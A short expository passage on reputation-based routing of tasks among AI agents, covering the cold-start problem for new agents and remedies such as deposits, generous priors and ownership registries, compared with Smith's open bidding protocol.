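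Choosing agents by reputation makes it hard for a good new agent to get started. Suppose an established agent solves 70% of tasks and a new one would solve 80%. The router has no record of the newcomer, so it scores it as if it had solved five of ten earlier tasks. At its true success rate, the newcomer would need about 20 tasks to overtake the established agent. But a router that always picks the agent with the best record would never give the newcomer its first task. Deliberately trying out new agents would solve this, but it would use many tasks in a large pool.

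A deposit could help a newcomer, because a provider confident in its agent could offer to cover the cost of failures. But this favours providers with money to risk. A router could also rate newcomers more generously, but providers of bad agents could then escape a poor record by registering again under a new name. A registry that verifies who owns each agent would make this harder, but the market would be less open than Smith's protocol, in which a new computer could start bidding without registering.
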